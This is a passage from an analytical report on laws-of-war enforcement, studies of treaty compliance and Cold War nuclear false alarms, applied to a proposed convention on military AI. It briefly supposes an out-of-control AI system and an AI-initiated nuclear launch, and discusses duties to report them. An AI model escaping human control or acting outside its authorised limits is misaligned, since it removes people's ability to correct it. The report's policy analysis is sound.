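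The enemy can also exert a cruder form of pressure, since armies have a reason to treat prisoners decently when the other side holds prisoners too. Legally, though, a state must keep to the conventions even if its enemy does not. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make an enemy stop its own violations. The 1949 conventions forbid reprisals against the wounded, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. Protocol I extends the ban to civilians generally, though Britain reserved a limited right to respond in kind. These limits give up some deterrence, but reprisals usually harm people who had nothing to do with the original crime. The foreign governments whose citizens were killed in the convoy strike could not have used reprisals lawfully or sensibly.

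Reciprocity plays a larger role in weapons treaties. Many states joined the 1925 ban on poison gas on condition that they could retaliate with gas if attacked with it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could include a similar condition, but each side would have to know whether the other was using them. For nuclear weapons the condition would be perverse, because a government that responded to a rival's automatic launch system by building its own would add a second machine that could start a war by mistake.

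### Outsiders with a right to look

#### Neutral states

Under the 1949 conventions, each warring state is supposed to appoint a Protecting Power, a neutral country that looks after its interests and citizens in territory the enemy controls. The enemy has to accept the choice, and governments at war rarely agree on one. They have used the system in only about five conflicts since 1949, most recently the Falklands War of 1982. Gaza had no Protecting Power to take up the convoy case.

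Neutral intermediaries have been more useful for carrying messages. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, under diplomatic law rather than the Geneva Conventions. In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the United States used the Swiss channel to urge Iran not to escalate. A convention on rogue AI could require states to name an intermediary in peacetime, when they are more likely to agree, and to test the connection regularly.

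#### Visits to prisoners

The Red Cross has a much stronger position. Under the Third Convention, its delegates may visit prisoners of war wherever they are held, choose how long to stay and speak to them without witnesses. A state may refuse visits only exceptionally and temporarily, for imperative military reasons. The delegates report to the detaining authorities in confidence, which makes it easier for governments to admit them. But they still need those authorities to let them in. Israel suspended visits to Palestinian detainees after the attacks of October 2023, and Hamas did not let the Red Cross visit its hostages.

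These visits would not have helped in the convoy case, because they concern people in custody rather than attacks. They do suggest what inspection of human control might look like. A visitor to a targeting centre could:

- sit at an operator's screen and see what information it gives before a strike;
- compare the number of approvals in a shift with the number of people on duty;
- read the records of a sample of strikes, including those that operators refused;
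- watch someone test the stop mechanism;
- interview operators without their commander in the room.

Comparing the number of approvals with the number of staff may be the most revealing check, since it needs no access to source code. If two officers approved 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, and both had to review each one, they had at most two minutes per target. An army would still worry about exposing its sensors and methods. It could also restore its old settings after the visitor left, whereas a prison camp takes longer to disguise. Confidential reporting would ease the worry about exposure, but it would not stop an army from changing the settings back. Arms inspectors would have to work out which technical checks could catch such changes.

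#### The fact-finding commission

Article 90 of Protocol I created a standing commission to investigate alleged grave breaches (the most serious violations of the conventions) and other serious breaches of the law. If both the accusing and the accused state have recognised the commission's authority in advance, it may open an inquiry without further consent; otherwise the accused state has to agree. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that recognises this authority. Russia withdrew its recognition in 2019.

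The commission has worked on only two cases, both under a different power, which lets it offer its "good offices" to restore respect for the law. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, calls this a workaround. The consent rules in Article 90 refer to an "enquiry", so the commission can argue that they do not cover good offices. Braverman supports the practice but sees how a hostile government could attack it. The commission's own rules of procedure treat good offices as following an inquiry, and the negotiators of the 1970s adopted the consent rules because some states regarded compulsory investigations as an intolerable intrusion.

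In 2017 the commission investigated an explosion in eastern Ukraine that had killed a paramedic on a patrol of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The forensic team it assembled concluded within months that nobody had targeted the patrol, as OSCE (2017) announced. In the second case, the convoy, the commission offered its help to the governments whose citizens had died, and Poland accepted. Israel does not recognise the commission, so a formal inquiry would have needed Israel's consent. According to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025), Poland received a confidential report on 18 October 2024. Israel's military closed the case almost two years later.

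Braverman argues that the commission's confidentiality keeps it from becoming a propaganda tool, unlike public UN inquiries. UN inquiries are much more common, with 79 authorised since 1963, only five with the express consent of the state under investigation. They can proceed without that consent because witnesses, videos and satellite images are often available elsewhere. The best evidence of an AI incident would be on military servers, so a commission for an AI convention would need authority that did not depend on the suspected state's consent, a duty on states to preserve system logs, and engineers who could interpret them. Governments have shown little willingness to accept such arrangements, and rejected a new mechanism for compliance with humanitarian law in 2015 and again in 2019.

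### Courts

The conventions' strictest enforcement rule covers grave breaches, which include wilful killing, torture and inhuman treatment of protected people. Protocol I added some unlawful attacks to the list, such as deliberately attacking civilians. Every party must make these acts crimes, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. In 1994, for example, a Danish court convicted Refik Sarić, a Bosnian refugee, of abusing prisoners in a camp in Bosnia.

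Sarić was in Denmark, where some of his victims could recognise him, but the convoy's attackers were in Israel. Prosecutors in Przemyśl, the home town of the Polish victim, Damian Soból, opened a murder investigation. A Polish deputy foreign minister later said it "has not moved forward" because Israel was not cooperating, according to a press report archived by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Poland was still asking for explanations and materials in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026).

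International courts can act when national ones fail, though they face similar obstacles. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia charged 161 people and eventually accounted for all of them, but it had the Security Council's backing and years of Western pressure on the governments sheltering suspects. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in 2002, relies on its member states to make arrests. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members. In 2023 the court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, but Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024.

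The ICC does have jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza, because Palestine is a member. Its 2024 warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister rest mainly on the deprivation of food, water and other essentials, not on the convoy. To prosecute the convoy attack, a prosecutor would have to show that the attackers intended to hit civilians or aid workers. If they honestly believed that the cars were carrying gunmen, as the military maintained, the mistake could be a complete defence.

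### Who would answer for an automated strike

That defence would come up constantly with autonomous weapons. Suppose that the drone described earlier, which picks its own target when jamming cuts the radio link, destroys a bus full of civilians because its software has classified the bus as an army truck. There are several people a prosecutor might consider:

- The operator launched the drone to hit military vehicles. She is guilty if she meant it to hit civilians, or knew that it would, but probably not if she trusted it.
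- Her commander is liable for an unlawful order. He can also be liable for crimes by subordinates that he should have known about and failed to prevent. But a drone cannot commit a crime, so if the operator committed none, this second rule gives the prosecutor nothing to work with.
- The developer may have written the software years earlier in another country. Under ICC rules, helping with a crime generally requires the purpose of facilitating it.
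- The official who approved the weapon may have relied on test results that did not include buses.

The state would still owe compensation under Protocol I, whichever person was at fault, but nobody would go to prison.

The size of the gap depends on how courts treat recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. If tests had shown the drone mistaking one bus in ten for a truck, and the commander had used it on a busy road anyway, the Yugoslavia tribunal might have convicted him, because it held that "wilful" attacks on civilians could include reckless ones. The ICC normally requires intent, or knowledge that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events, and one chance in ten may not be enough. A commander who releases a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it attacks anything that moves would be committing a crime under either standard. Using software would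 not excuse him, because his own decision to release the weapon was unlawful.

An AI convention could close much of the gap by criminalising conduct that is easier to prove than an intention to kill, such as disabling a stop mechanism, operating a weapon outside its approved area or concealing failed tests. It could also require each deployment to have a named officer who has seen the test results. That officer could not plead ignorance of the error rate, though a court would still have to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

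### Why punishment is of little use against a nuclear launch

Criminal law deters people who expect to be alive, identifiable and within reach of a court after the crime. A nuclear exchange might leave no functioning court. The threat of prosecution also couldn't deter anyone at the moment of an AI-initiated launch, since by definition no person decides on it. The people most responsible would be those who had connected the software to the missiles, perhaps decades earlier, believing it would never fire by mistake.

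The legal position is weak too. Most nuclear-armed states are not members of the ICC. France is a member, but declared when it joined that the court's war crimes article covers only conventional weapons.

A convention would have to apply earlier, when such a system is built or connected. Human Rights Watch points out that the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions prohibit development and production as well as use. The chemical weapons treaty also requires its parties to make the banned activities crimes under domestic law. Under a similar rule, an engineer who linked warning software to the launch command would commit a crime by doing so, in peacetime, while courts were still functioning. However, the engineer's own government would normally have ordered the work and would also control the prosecutors. A domestic offence might still give officials grounds to refuse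 such an order, but other governments would want to check for themselves.

### Reviewing weapons before anyone uses them

Article 36 of Protocol I is the only enforcement route that applies before anyone is hurt. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Typically, military lawyers check for a specific ban, then work with engineers and doctors to assess whether the weapon can distinguish its targets and what injuries it causes. They may reject the weapon or attach conditions.

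Most parties to the protocol seem to do little to review their weapons. Researchers usually count around twenty states known to have a formal review procedure. Others may review weapons quietly or rely on the seller's assessment. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s without joining the protocol. States do not have to publish their results or even report that a review took place.

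Even a careful review covers only the version of the weapon that was reviewed. An artillery shell behaves much the same ten years after its approval, but a target-recognition model may change every time engineers retrain it, for example because the enemy has adopted new camouflage. The new version could be better at finding tanks but worse at recognising ambulances. Repeating the full review for each update might take longer than the update stays useful, but without it the army would be using a weapon no lawyer has assessed. If the software learns during a mission, there may be no final version to review.

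Performance also depends on where people use the system. A model that separates trucks from buses in an open desert can fail in a snowy city with the same code. It is debatable whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. A government could classify it as office equipment, although the software may affect who dies as much as the missile does. The article is even less likely to cover AI for nuclear warning, especially for Britain and France.

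An AI convention would need to define when a changed system counts as new. Retraining on new data, adding a type of target and moving to a different environment are reasonable grounds for treating a system as new. Small updates could go through a fixed set of automated tests, with lawyers involved if error rates rose above an agreed level. But the text negotiators adopted in September 2026 left out reviews of modified systems, according to France's delegate. Reviews also have limits. A review would not have saved the convoy, because officers misjudged the target and were attacking it with ordinary weapons.

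### Do the Conventions fail?

The Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*, the website of a Red Cross-backed campaign for international humanitarian law (IHL), counts around 130 armed conflicts and more than 1,600 attacks on health facilities in 2024. Hospitals supported by the Red Cross admitted about 50% more people with weapon wounds that year than the year before. In September 2026, a UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, and it confirmed crimes against humanity by Iran's government against its own people, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). In December, AFP's *UN urges action on Israeli 'war crimes' in Lebanon* (2026) covered a UN report accusing Israel of war crimes in Lebanon. Israel replied that Hezbollah was solely responsible.

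Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa started the campaign with the Red Cross in 2024. It had 118 member states by August 2026 and 133 when it adopted a declaration in Jordan on 7 December. The members pledged to review and adjust their support for warring parties in light of how well those parties comply with the law, according to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026). If governments kept that promise, it would give "ensure respect" some of the force it lacked in the convoy case. The members also affirmed that military AI must remain under human control. The declaration is a political commitment rather than a treaty. Israel and Myanmar did not sign it, according to AsiaOne's *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026).

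According to the declaration, the main problem is that governments don't implement existing legal protections, not that there are too few of them. Sceptics can use this argument against an AI convention, since it would depend on the same governments that neglect the old treaties. The argument is stronger for attacks on civilians, which the law already forbids, than for nuclear launches, because no treaty yet requires a human to make the launch decision.

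Defenders of the Conventions answer that violations are easier to see than compliance. The news usually doesn't report that a pilot turned back because there was a hospital next to the target, as it would if the hospital had been bombed, and nobody keeps a worldwide count of such decisions. The 1,600 attacks therefore show that the law often fails, but not how many more there would have been without it. Defenders can add that accused governments seldom claim a right to kill civilians. Israel called the convoy strike a mistake, and Myanmar's government denies that its army committed genocide. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence that the rules restrain anyone, but they do suggest that governments see a disadvantage in openly rejecting the rules. Measuring how much restraint the law produces requires comparing many wars, with and without treaty commitments.

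The reply would be harder to make for a rule on human control, because violations would also be hidden. Journalists and UN investigators can establish that a missile hit a hospital, but they cannot tell from the rubble whether an officer studied the target for ten minutes, approved it in two seconds or never saw it.

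## Statistical studies of whether treaties restrain states in war

The Geneva Academy, a research centre for humanitarian law, surveyed 23 armed conflicts between July 2024 and the end of 2025 and concluded that well over 100,000 civilians had died in each of the two years, according to Dawan Africa's *International humanitarian law at breaking point* (2026). Political scientists have tried to estimate how treaties affect such tolls by comparing members with non-members across many wars, and their answers depend a good deal on which rule they study.

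### The killing of civilians

In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) estimated how many enemy civilians each side intentionally killed in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They used regression to estimate how joining the Hague or Geneva Conventions related to the number of civilians killed, holding constant other factors including the type of government, the balance of military power and the length of the war. They found no evidence that signatories killed fewer civilians than other states did, even when the signatories were democracies or both sides had joined.

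Military circumstances predicted the killing much better. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, and wars for expansive aims such as conquest. The paper's explanation is that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

The result held up when they left out the two world wars or military occupations, and when they counted a treaty that only one side had ratified. But it does not show that the Conventions have no effect. For most of the period, the treaties contained few rules on attacks from the air, since governments did not agree on detailed rules for attacks until Protocol I of 1977. Comparing members with non-members would also miss any restraint the two groups share, for example if non-members follow the same rules as custom.

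### Gas, prisoners and reciprocity

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, asked a broader question and got a more encouraging answer. His data run from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to Chilton, a legal scholar who reviewed Morrow's later book. Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan or the United States and Germany in the Second World War. He scored how well each state in a pair followed the rules on nine issues, including prisoners and civilians.

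Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but that ratification made no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* found a similar split in peacetime. Respect for human rights was more likely to improve after ratification in democracies and in countries whose citizens belonged to many international non-governmental organisations. In very autocratic states with weak civil society, ratification had no effect and was sometimes associated with more violations.

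Morrow also found that reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified, with each side's conduct following the other's more closely. His theory is that the laws of war have to be self-enforcing, because enemies have no higher authority to appeal to. A rule survives if each side does best by keeping it when the other does, and if both expect it to be kept. Ratifying a treaty helps by making that expectation public. Reciprocity can also spread violations, because retaliation in kind gives the enemy a reason to retaliate too.

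Compliance differed sharply between issues. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, writes that states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, while limits on targeting civilians have generally failed. The rules on prisoners worked in some wars and failed in others. This variation explains part of the apparent conflict with Valentino and colleagues, who studied the targeting of civilians, where compliance was worst. Some conflict remains because they found no benefit from ratification even among democracies.

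### Who is able to break the rule

Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* links differences in compliance between issues to how easily individuals can break the rules on their own. Gas warfare needs stockpiles, protective equipment and orders from above, so a government that wants to keep the rule usually can. A soldier can kill a prisoner without anyone's permission, so a government may want him to obey the law and still fail to control him.

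Morrow recounts an episode that involved both kinds of violence. On 19 June 1945, American aircraft dropped incendiary bombs on the Japanese city of Fukuoka and destroyed 22% of its buildings. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor's broadcast announcing surrender, a group of officers at Fukuoka took seventeen captured American airmen outside the city and beheaded them. Japan had made air raids on its territory punishable by death. The colonel in charge later testified that the law was meant to prevent further raids, but the raids had already ended when the airmen were killed.

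The bombing, though, was official policy, and a disciplined air force carried it out. A government with central control of its forces can break a rule on a large scale as well as keep it. This fits Valentino and colleagues' finding that much of the killing follows from strategy. Ill-disciplined soldiers therefore only partly explain why the rules on civilians have done badly. The ban on gas may also have a better record partly because armies found gas less useful than bombing, and no experiment can separate the two explanations.

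Training is the usual remedy for violations by individual soldiers. Armies have spent heavily on it, but little systematic quantitative research had examined whether it changes conduct in battle, according to the ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024). Earlier studies mostly measured soldiers' attitudes.

### States that join were often different already

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because governments choose which treaties to join and may choose the ones they already meant to keep. Suppose twenty states are at war. Ten have restrained governments that will each kill 100 civilians, and ten have ruthless governments that will each kill 1,000. Eight of the restrained governments and two of the ruthless ones join a treaty, and none of them changes its behaviour. Members will kill an average of 280 civilians each and non-members an average of 820,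 even though the treaty has no effect.

| | Restrained governments (100 killed by each) | Ruthless governments (1,000 killed by each) | Average killed per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 2 | 280 |
| Non-members | 2 | 8 | 820 |

Members kill about two-thirds fewer civilians on average, although the treaty has saved no lives. A researcher who knew which governments were ruthless would compare members with equally ruthless non-members and find no difference. In practice, researchers have only rough indicators of ruthlessness, such as whether a state is a democracy.

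Now suppose the treaty also makes every member cut its killings by a fifth. The members' average falls to 224, and the gap between the groups grows to 73%. The treaty has a real effect of 20%, but a much larger difference between the groups existed beforehand. A treaty can thus screen and constrain at the same time, as Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argued in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They were replying to another political scientist, Jana von Stein, who had argued that selection explained much of a monetary treaty's apparent effect. Simmons and Hopkins matched members with similar non-members and still found a substantial effect.

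Matching can only adjust for characteristics that somebody has measured, and the bias from unmeasured ones can be large. *WTO Membership Linked to Unrelated Outcomes* describes a check on 94 statistical models from sixteen studies. Membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had a statistically significant association with about 34% of the outcomes, many of which it had no plausible reason to affect. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold.

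Selection effects usually make a treaty look more effective than it is, so they do not easily explain away the negative result of Valentino and colleagues. Selection could have hidden a benefit only if the states that joined were more inclined, or under more pressure, to kill civilians. This is possible, since Simmons and Allison Danner found that the states that joined the ICC most readily were those least vulnerable and those most vulnerable to a case against their citizens.

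### A review of 53 treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, covered 53 treaties from every field. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, as Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

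Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, their summary for policymakers, that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

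There is little evidence for that advice. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had an enforcement mechanism, and only two of the five environmental treaties did. The case for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore depends on those two treaties. The review included no humanitarian treaty with sanctions, so drafters cannot use it to judge whether sanctions would make one work. Trade treaties did well with or without enforcement, possibly because members gain from keeping them, but the WTO result is a reason for some caution about that finding too.

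The team also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier suggests that the attention and contact between governments during negotiations may matter more than the legal duty. Selection could also explain the difference, since governments may sign when they have already decided to change. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups also tended to do better, but small groups are often already like-minded.

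### Does the threat of prosecution deter?

Researchers have also studied whether the International Criminal Court (ICC), which can punish individuals, restrains governments in ways that ratifying a treaty alone may not. The best-known study, by Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons (2016), compared 101 countries with a history of civil war over the years 1989 to 2011. Their model predicted that a government that had joined the court would kill about 53 civilians where one that had not would kill 100. The reduction was larger in countries that received a lot of foreign aid. Membership had no effect on killings by rebels, but rebels killed fewer civilians when the prosecutor was opening more investigations and obtaining more arrest warrants.

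The obvious objection is selection. OpenGlobalRights' *To prevent atrocities count on politics first law late* notes that in many of these countries the killings had declined in the year or so before ratification. The court could have helped prevent backsliding, but it could not have caused the earlier decline. Jo and Simmons matched members with similar non-members and got much the same result, which partly answers the objection.

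Later work has not settled the matter. Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, reviews studies with conflicting results. One, on civil wars in Africa, found signs that the ICC deterred rebels but not governments, roughly the reverse of what Jo and Simmons found for membership. Another suggested that ICC interventions might worsen sexual violence by government forces. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, atrocities and the recruitment of children increased around the conviction of one rebel leader in 2012, while violence declined around the surrender of another in 2013.

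Dancy's own models cover all countries from 1989 to 2020. He scored each sentence by an international court from 1 (less than a year in prison) to 6 (life) and added up the scores for each country's nationals over time. In countries with higher totals, massacres later killed fewer civilians. Because sentences come years after the crimes, he argues that they work mainly by expressing a norm rather than deterring offenders. His models control for ongoing conflicts and fixed differences between countries. But a running total can only rise, and courts tend to sentence people when a war is winding down or over, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

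*Without an army* handles this better. It compares places where the ICC had indicted someone with a weighted group of places without indictments, and looks at how violence diverged afterwards. The study concludes that indictments reduce atrocities, even though the court had convicted only ten people. Armed groups linked to the accused often believe, sometimes wrongly, that they can ease the pressure by stopping their attacks. Kim (2026), in *Double Bound*, describes the opposite case, in which legal pressure closes off rebels' ways out of a war and they may attack civilians as a way to bargain.

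The most relevant recent result for an AI convention, on the chain of command, comes from *Effective Threat Ineffective Action* (2026), which examined one government under ICC scrutiny. It found a fall in killings by nationally commanded security forces, which were under direct presidential control. A further step by the prosecutor in 2020 had no comparable effect. The paper argues that by then the leadership had chosen repression and was relying on staying in power to avoid trial. Dancy cites a similar pattern from the former Yugoslavia, where armed groups with centralised structures and liberal supporters were more likely to respond to the threat of prosecution. A leader must therefore want restraint, and can impose it only on forces that obey.

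### What this implies for an AI convention

No study has measured the effect of a rule on military AI, so applying these findings to the convention is a matter of inference.

The ban on AI-initiated launch looks more like the rule on poison gas than the rule on prisoners. Connecting warning software to the launch command would take a government decision, money and specialists, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. A leader who wanted to comply with the ban could probably do so. A wider rule on AI in nuclear command would be harder to comply with, because an analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence without the leadership knowing.

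The comparison with gas fails on reciprocity, because no state could rely on retaliating in kind after an automated nuclear launch. *Order within Anarchy* also found that violations tend to come early in a war, and after an early automated launch, later compliance might not matter. Reciprocity would have to work in peacetime, with each state keeping AI disconnected from its nuclear launch systems as long as its rivals did the same. That requires some way of knowing what rivals have built and a judgement about when cheating would be advantageous.

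Selection matters for this ban too. The nuclear-armed states most willing to sign would probably be those that already intended to keep humans in charge, so their signatures might change little. Morrow's evidence also gives little reason to expect ratification alone to restrain Russia, China or North Korea, none of which is a democracy. The ban could still be useful if it made each side's expectations clear. Researchers will never be able to test it as they tested the Geneva Conventions, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and hopefully there will be no launches to count.

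A military command can build some rules on human control over lethal force into a weapon, but others depend on each operator. When a time limit or a list of permitted targets is locked in software, a few officials make a decision that would otherwise fall to thousands of soldiers. Morrow's findings suggest that states could comply with such rules more reliably than with a duty to review every recommendation carefully, which a tired operator can break by pressing a button too soon.

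However, a government can also loosen a central setting everywhere at once. If Valentino and colleagues are right, it will be most tempted to do so in a long war of attrition, when it may see wider target lists as a way to win. Locked settings protect civilians from careless or vengeful soldiers, but much less from a government that has decided to accept more civilian deaths.

**The duty to share information about rogue AI** has the least evidence behind it. Hoffman and colleagues found that transparency mechanisms did not help, which is discouraging, but those mechanisms mostly exposed how states treat their own people. A warning about an AI system that nobody controls could benefit the sender as well as the receiver, so the duty may be closer to a trade agreement than to a human rights treaty.

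Individuals could easily break the duty to warn, however. The first people to notice that a system is out of control may be a few engineers at a company or military laboratory, and they may prefer to fix the problem quietly. A government cannot pass on a warning it never received, so the duty would need a domestic law requiring operators to report to the government first.

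## False alarms and automation in nuclear command

No country has fired a nuclear weapon because of a false warning, so the closest evidence on AI-initiated launch comes from false alarms between 1979 and 1995, when American, Soviet and Russian officers had minutes to decide whether to believe what they were seeing. None of these alarms involved modern AI, but computers produced most of the false information.

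### How American officers judged a warning

In 1980, American warning satellites and radars sent data to NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD's computers passed their results to the Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. An intercontinental missile would arrive in about 30 minutes, and a submarine-launched missile could arrive much sooner.

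When a signal looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by phone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers. The last step, a "missile attack conference", included the president. Nobody had ever convened one, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the alarms.

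### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. Screens showed a mass raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars, which sent them some data by separate routes, showed no attack. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Jimmy Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). At least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off anyway, though the president was not aboard.

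Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning. Both may be true if the crews received the warning but their alert level stayed the same.

The most famous story from this period is harder to date. William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to 9 November 1979, but Forden says that alarm started shortly before nine in the morning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) links the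 story to a different alarm, which began in the middle of the night.

### 1980: a chip that typed the number 2

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false missile alert at the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) by inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, and later 220 more that had supposedly already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

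Officers told the senators' staff that they had doubted the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and officers at different command posts were seeing different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had done their jobs properly and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war.

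Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, is less impressed. About three minutes into the alarm, NORAD reported that its sensors were clear. More than twenty minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference, although by the senators' account every command post already thought the data were false. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. On 6 June the false numbers returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and SAC had its crews start their engines again.

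SAC's instructions at the time required alerting the bombers at any indication of a missile attack. Starting engines is easy to reverse, and the senators defended it as prudent. But the episode suggests that officers can disbelieve what a screen shows and still act on it because their checklist requires it. Later that month the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders not to move forces in response to such data without confirmation, according to a declassified military history published by the National Security Archive.

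### 1983: too few missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that satellites had detected a missile launch in the United States, then four more. The crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite's visual image did not confirm the launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

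Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He had to decide within minutes, before he could know whether he was right. "Twenty-three minutes later I realised that nothing had happened," he recalls in Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021). Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellite's false alarm.

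Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world from accidental nuclear escalation. Podvig thinks this overstates the danger. The alarm had apparently already gone up the chain of command automatically, and he thinks higher commanders would probably have recognised it as false. Soviet procedure also did not call for launch on warning. If the leaders had believed the alarm, they could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

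Petrov's judgement was good, but it was not the only protection, and it depended on the error being small. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake, and Petrov would certainly have lost his main reason for doubt.

### 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Russian radar detected it correctly, but to the technicians it resembled a missile launched from an American submarine and meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

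President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for conferring with military leaders, for the first time. Forden accepts this and thinks that the satellites watching American missile fields would have reassured Yeltsin. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase that day. No disinterested source has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the device to him the day after the alarm. Forden estimates that each of the four alarms lasted under ten minutes, but the June 1980 alarm lasted longer than that if the Pentagon's timeline is accurate.

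### How much four escapes can prove

These cases are good evidence of how warnings go wrong and what makes people doubt them, but not of how likely a mistaken launch is. Even if each of the four alarms had carried a one-in-five chance of causing a launch, there would still have been about a 41% chance that none did. Four false alarms without a launch therefore show neither that officers are reliable nor that war was close.

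The record is also selective. The American memos come from officials who had reasons to reassure the president. Almost no Soviet documents on such accidents exist, so Podvig relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, but he can't rule out others. These officers never faced a real attack, so nobody knows whether they would have dismissed a true warning for the same reasons.

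### Why most alarms would be false

Officers would have good reason to doubt an alarm even from excellent equipment, because real attacks are so rare. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or roughly 100 a year. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack.

Real missile launches caused some false alarms. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Better sensors would not have prevented that alarm, since the sensors had correctly detected a launch.

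Now suppose that software takes over the job of judging these events, under the following assumptions:

- 100 harmless but suspicious events occur each year.
- A real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average.
- The software recognises every real attack.
- It mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack.

Over 1,000 years, 100,000 harmless events would produce 100 false alarms, and there would be one real attack. Each alarm would have a 1 in 101 chance of being real, even though the software classifies 99.9% of harmless events correctly. In general, the chance that an alarm is real is a / (a + n × f), where a is the number of attacks per year, n is the number of harmless events per year, and f is the share of harmless events that the software mistakes for attacks.

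| Harmless events mistaken for an attack | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance an alarm is real, with one attack in 1,000 years | Chance an alarm is real, with one attack in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
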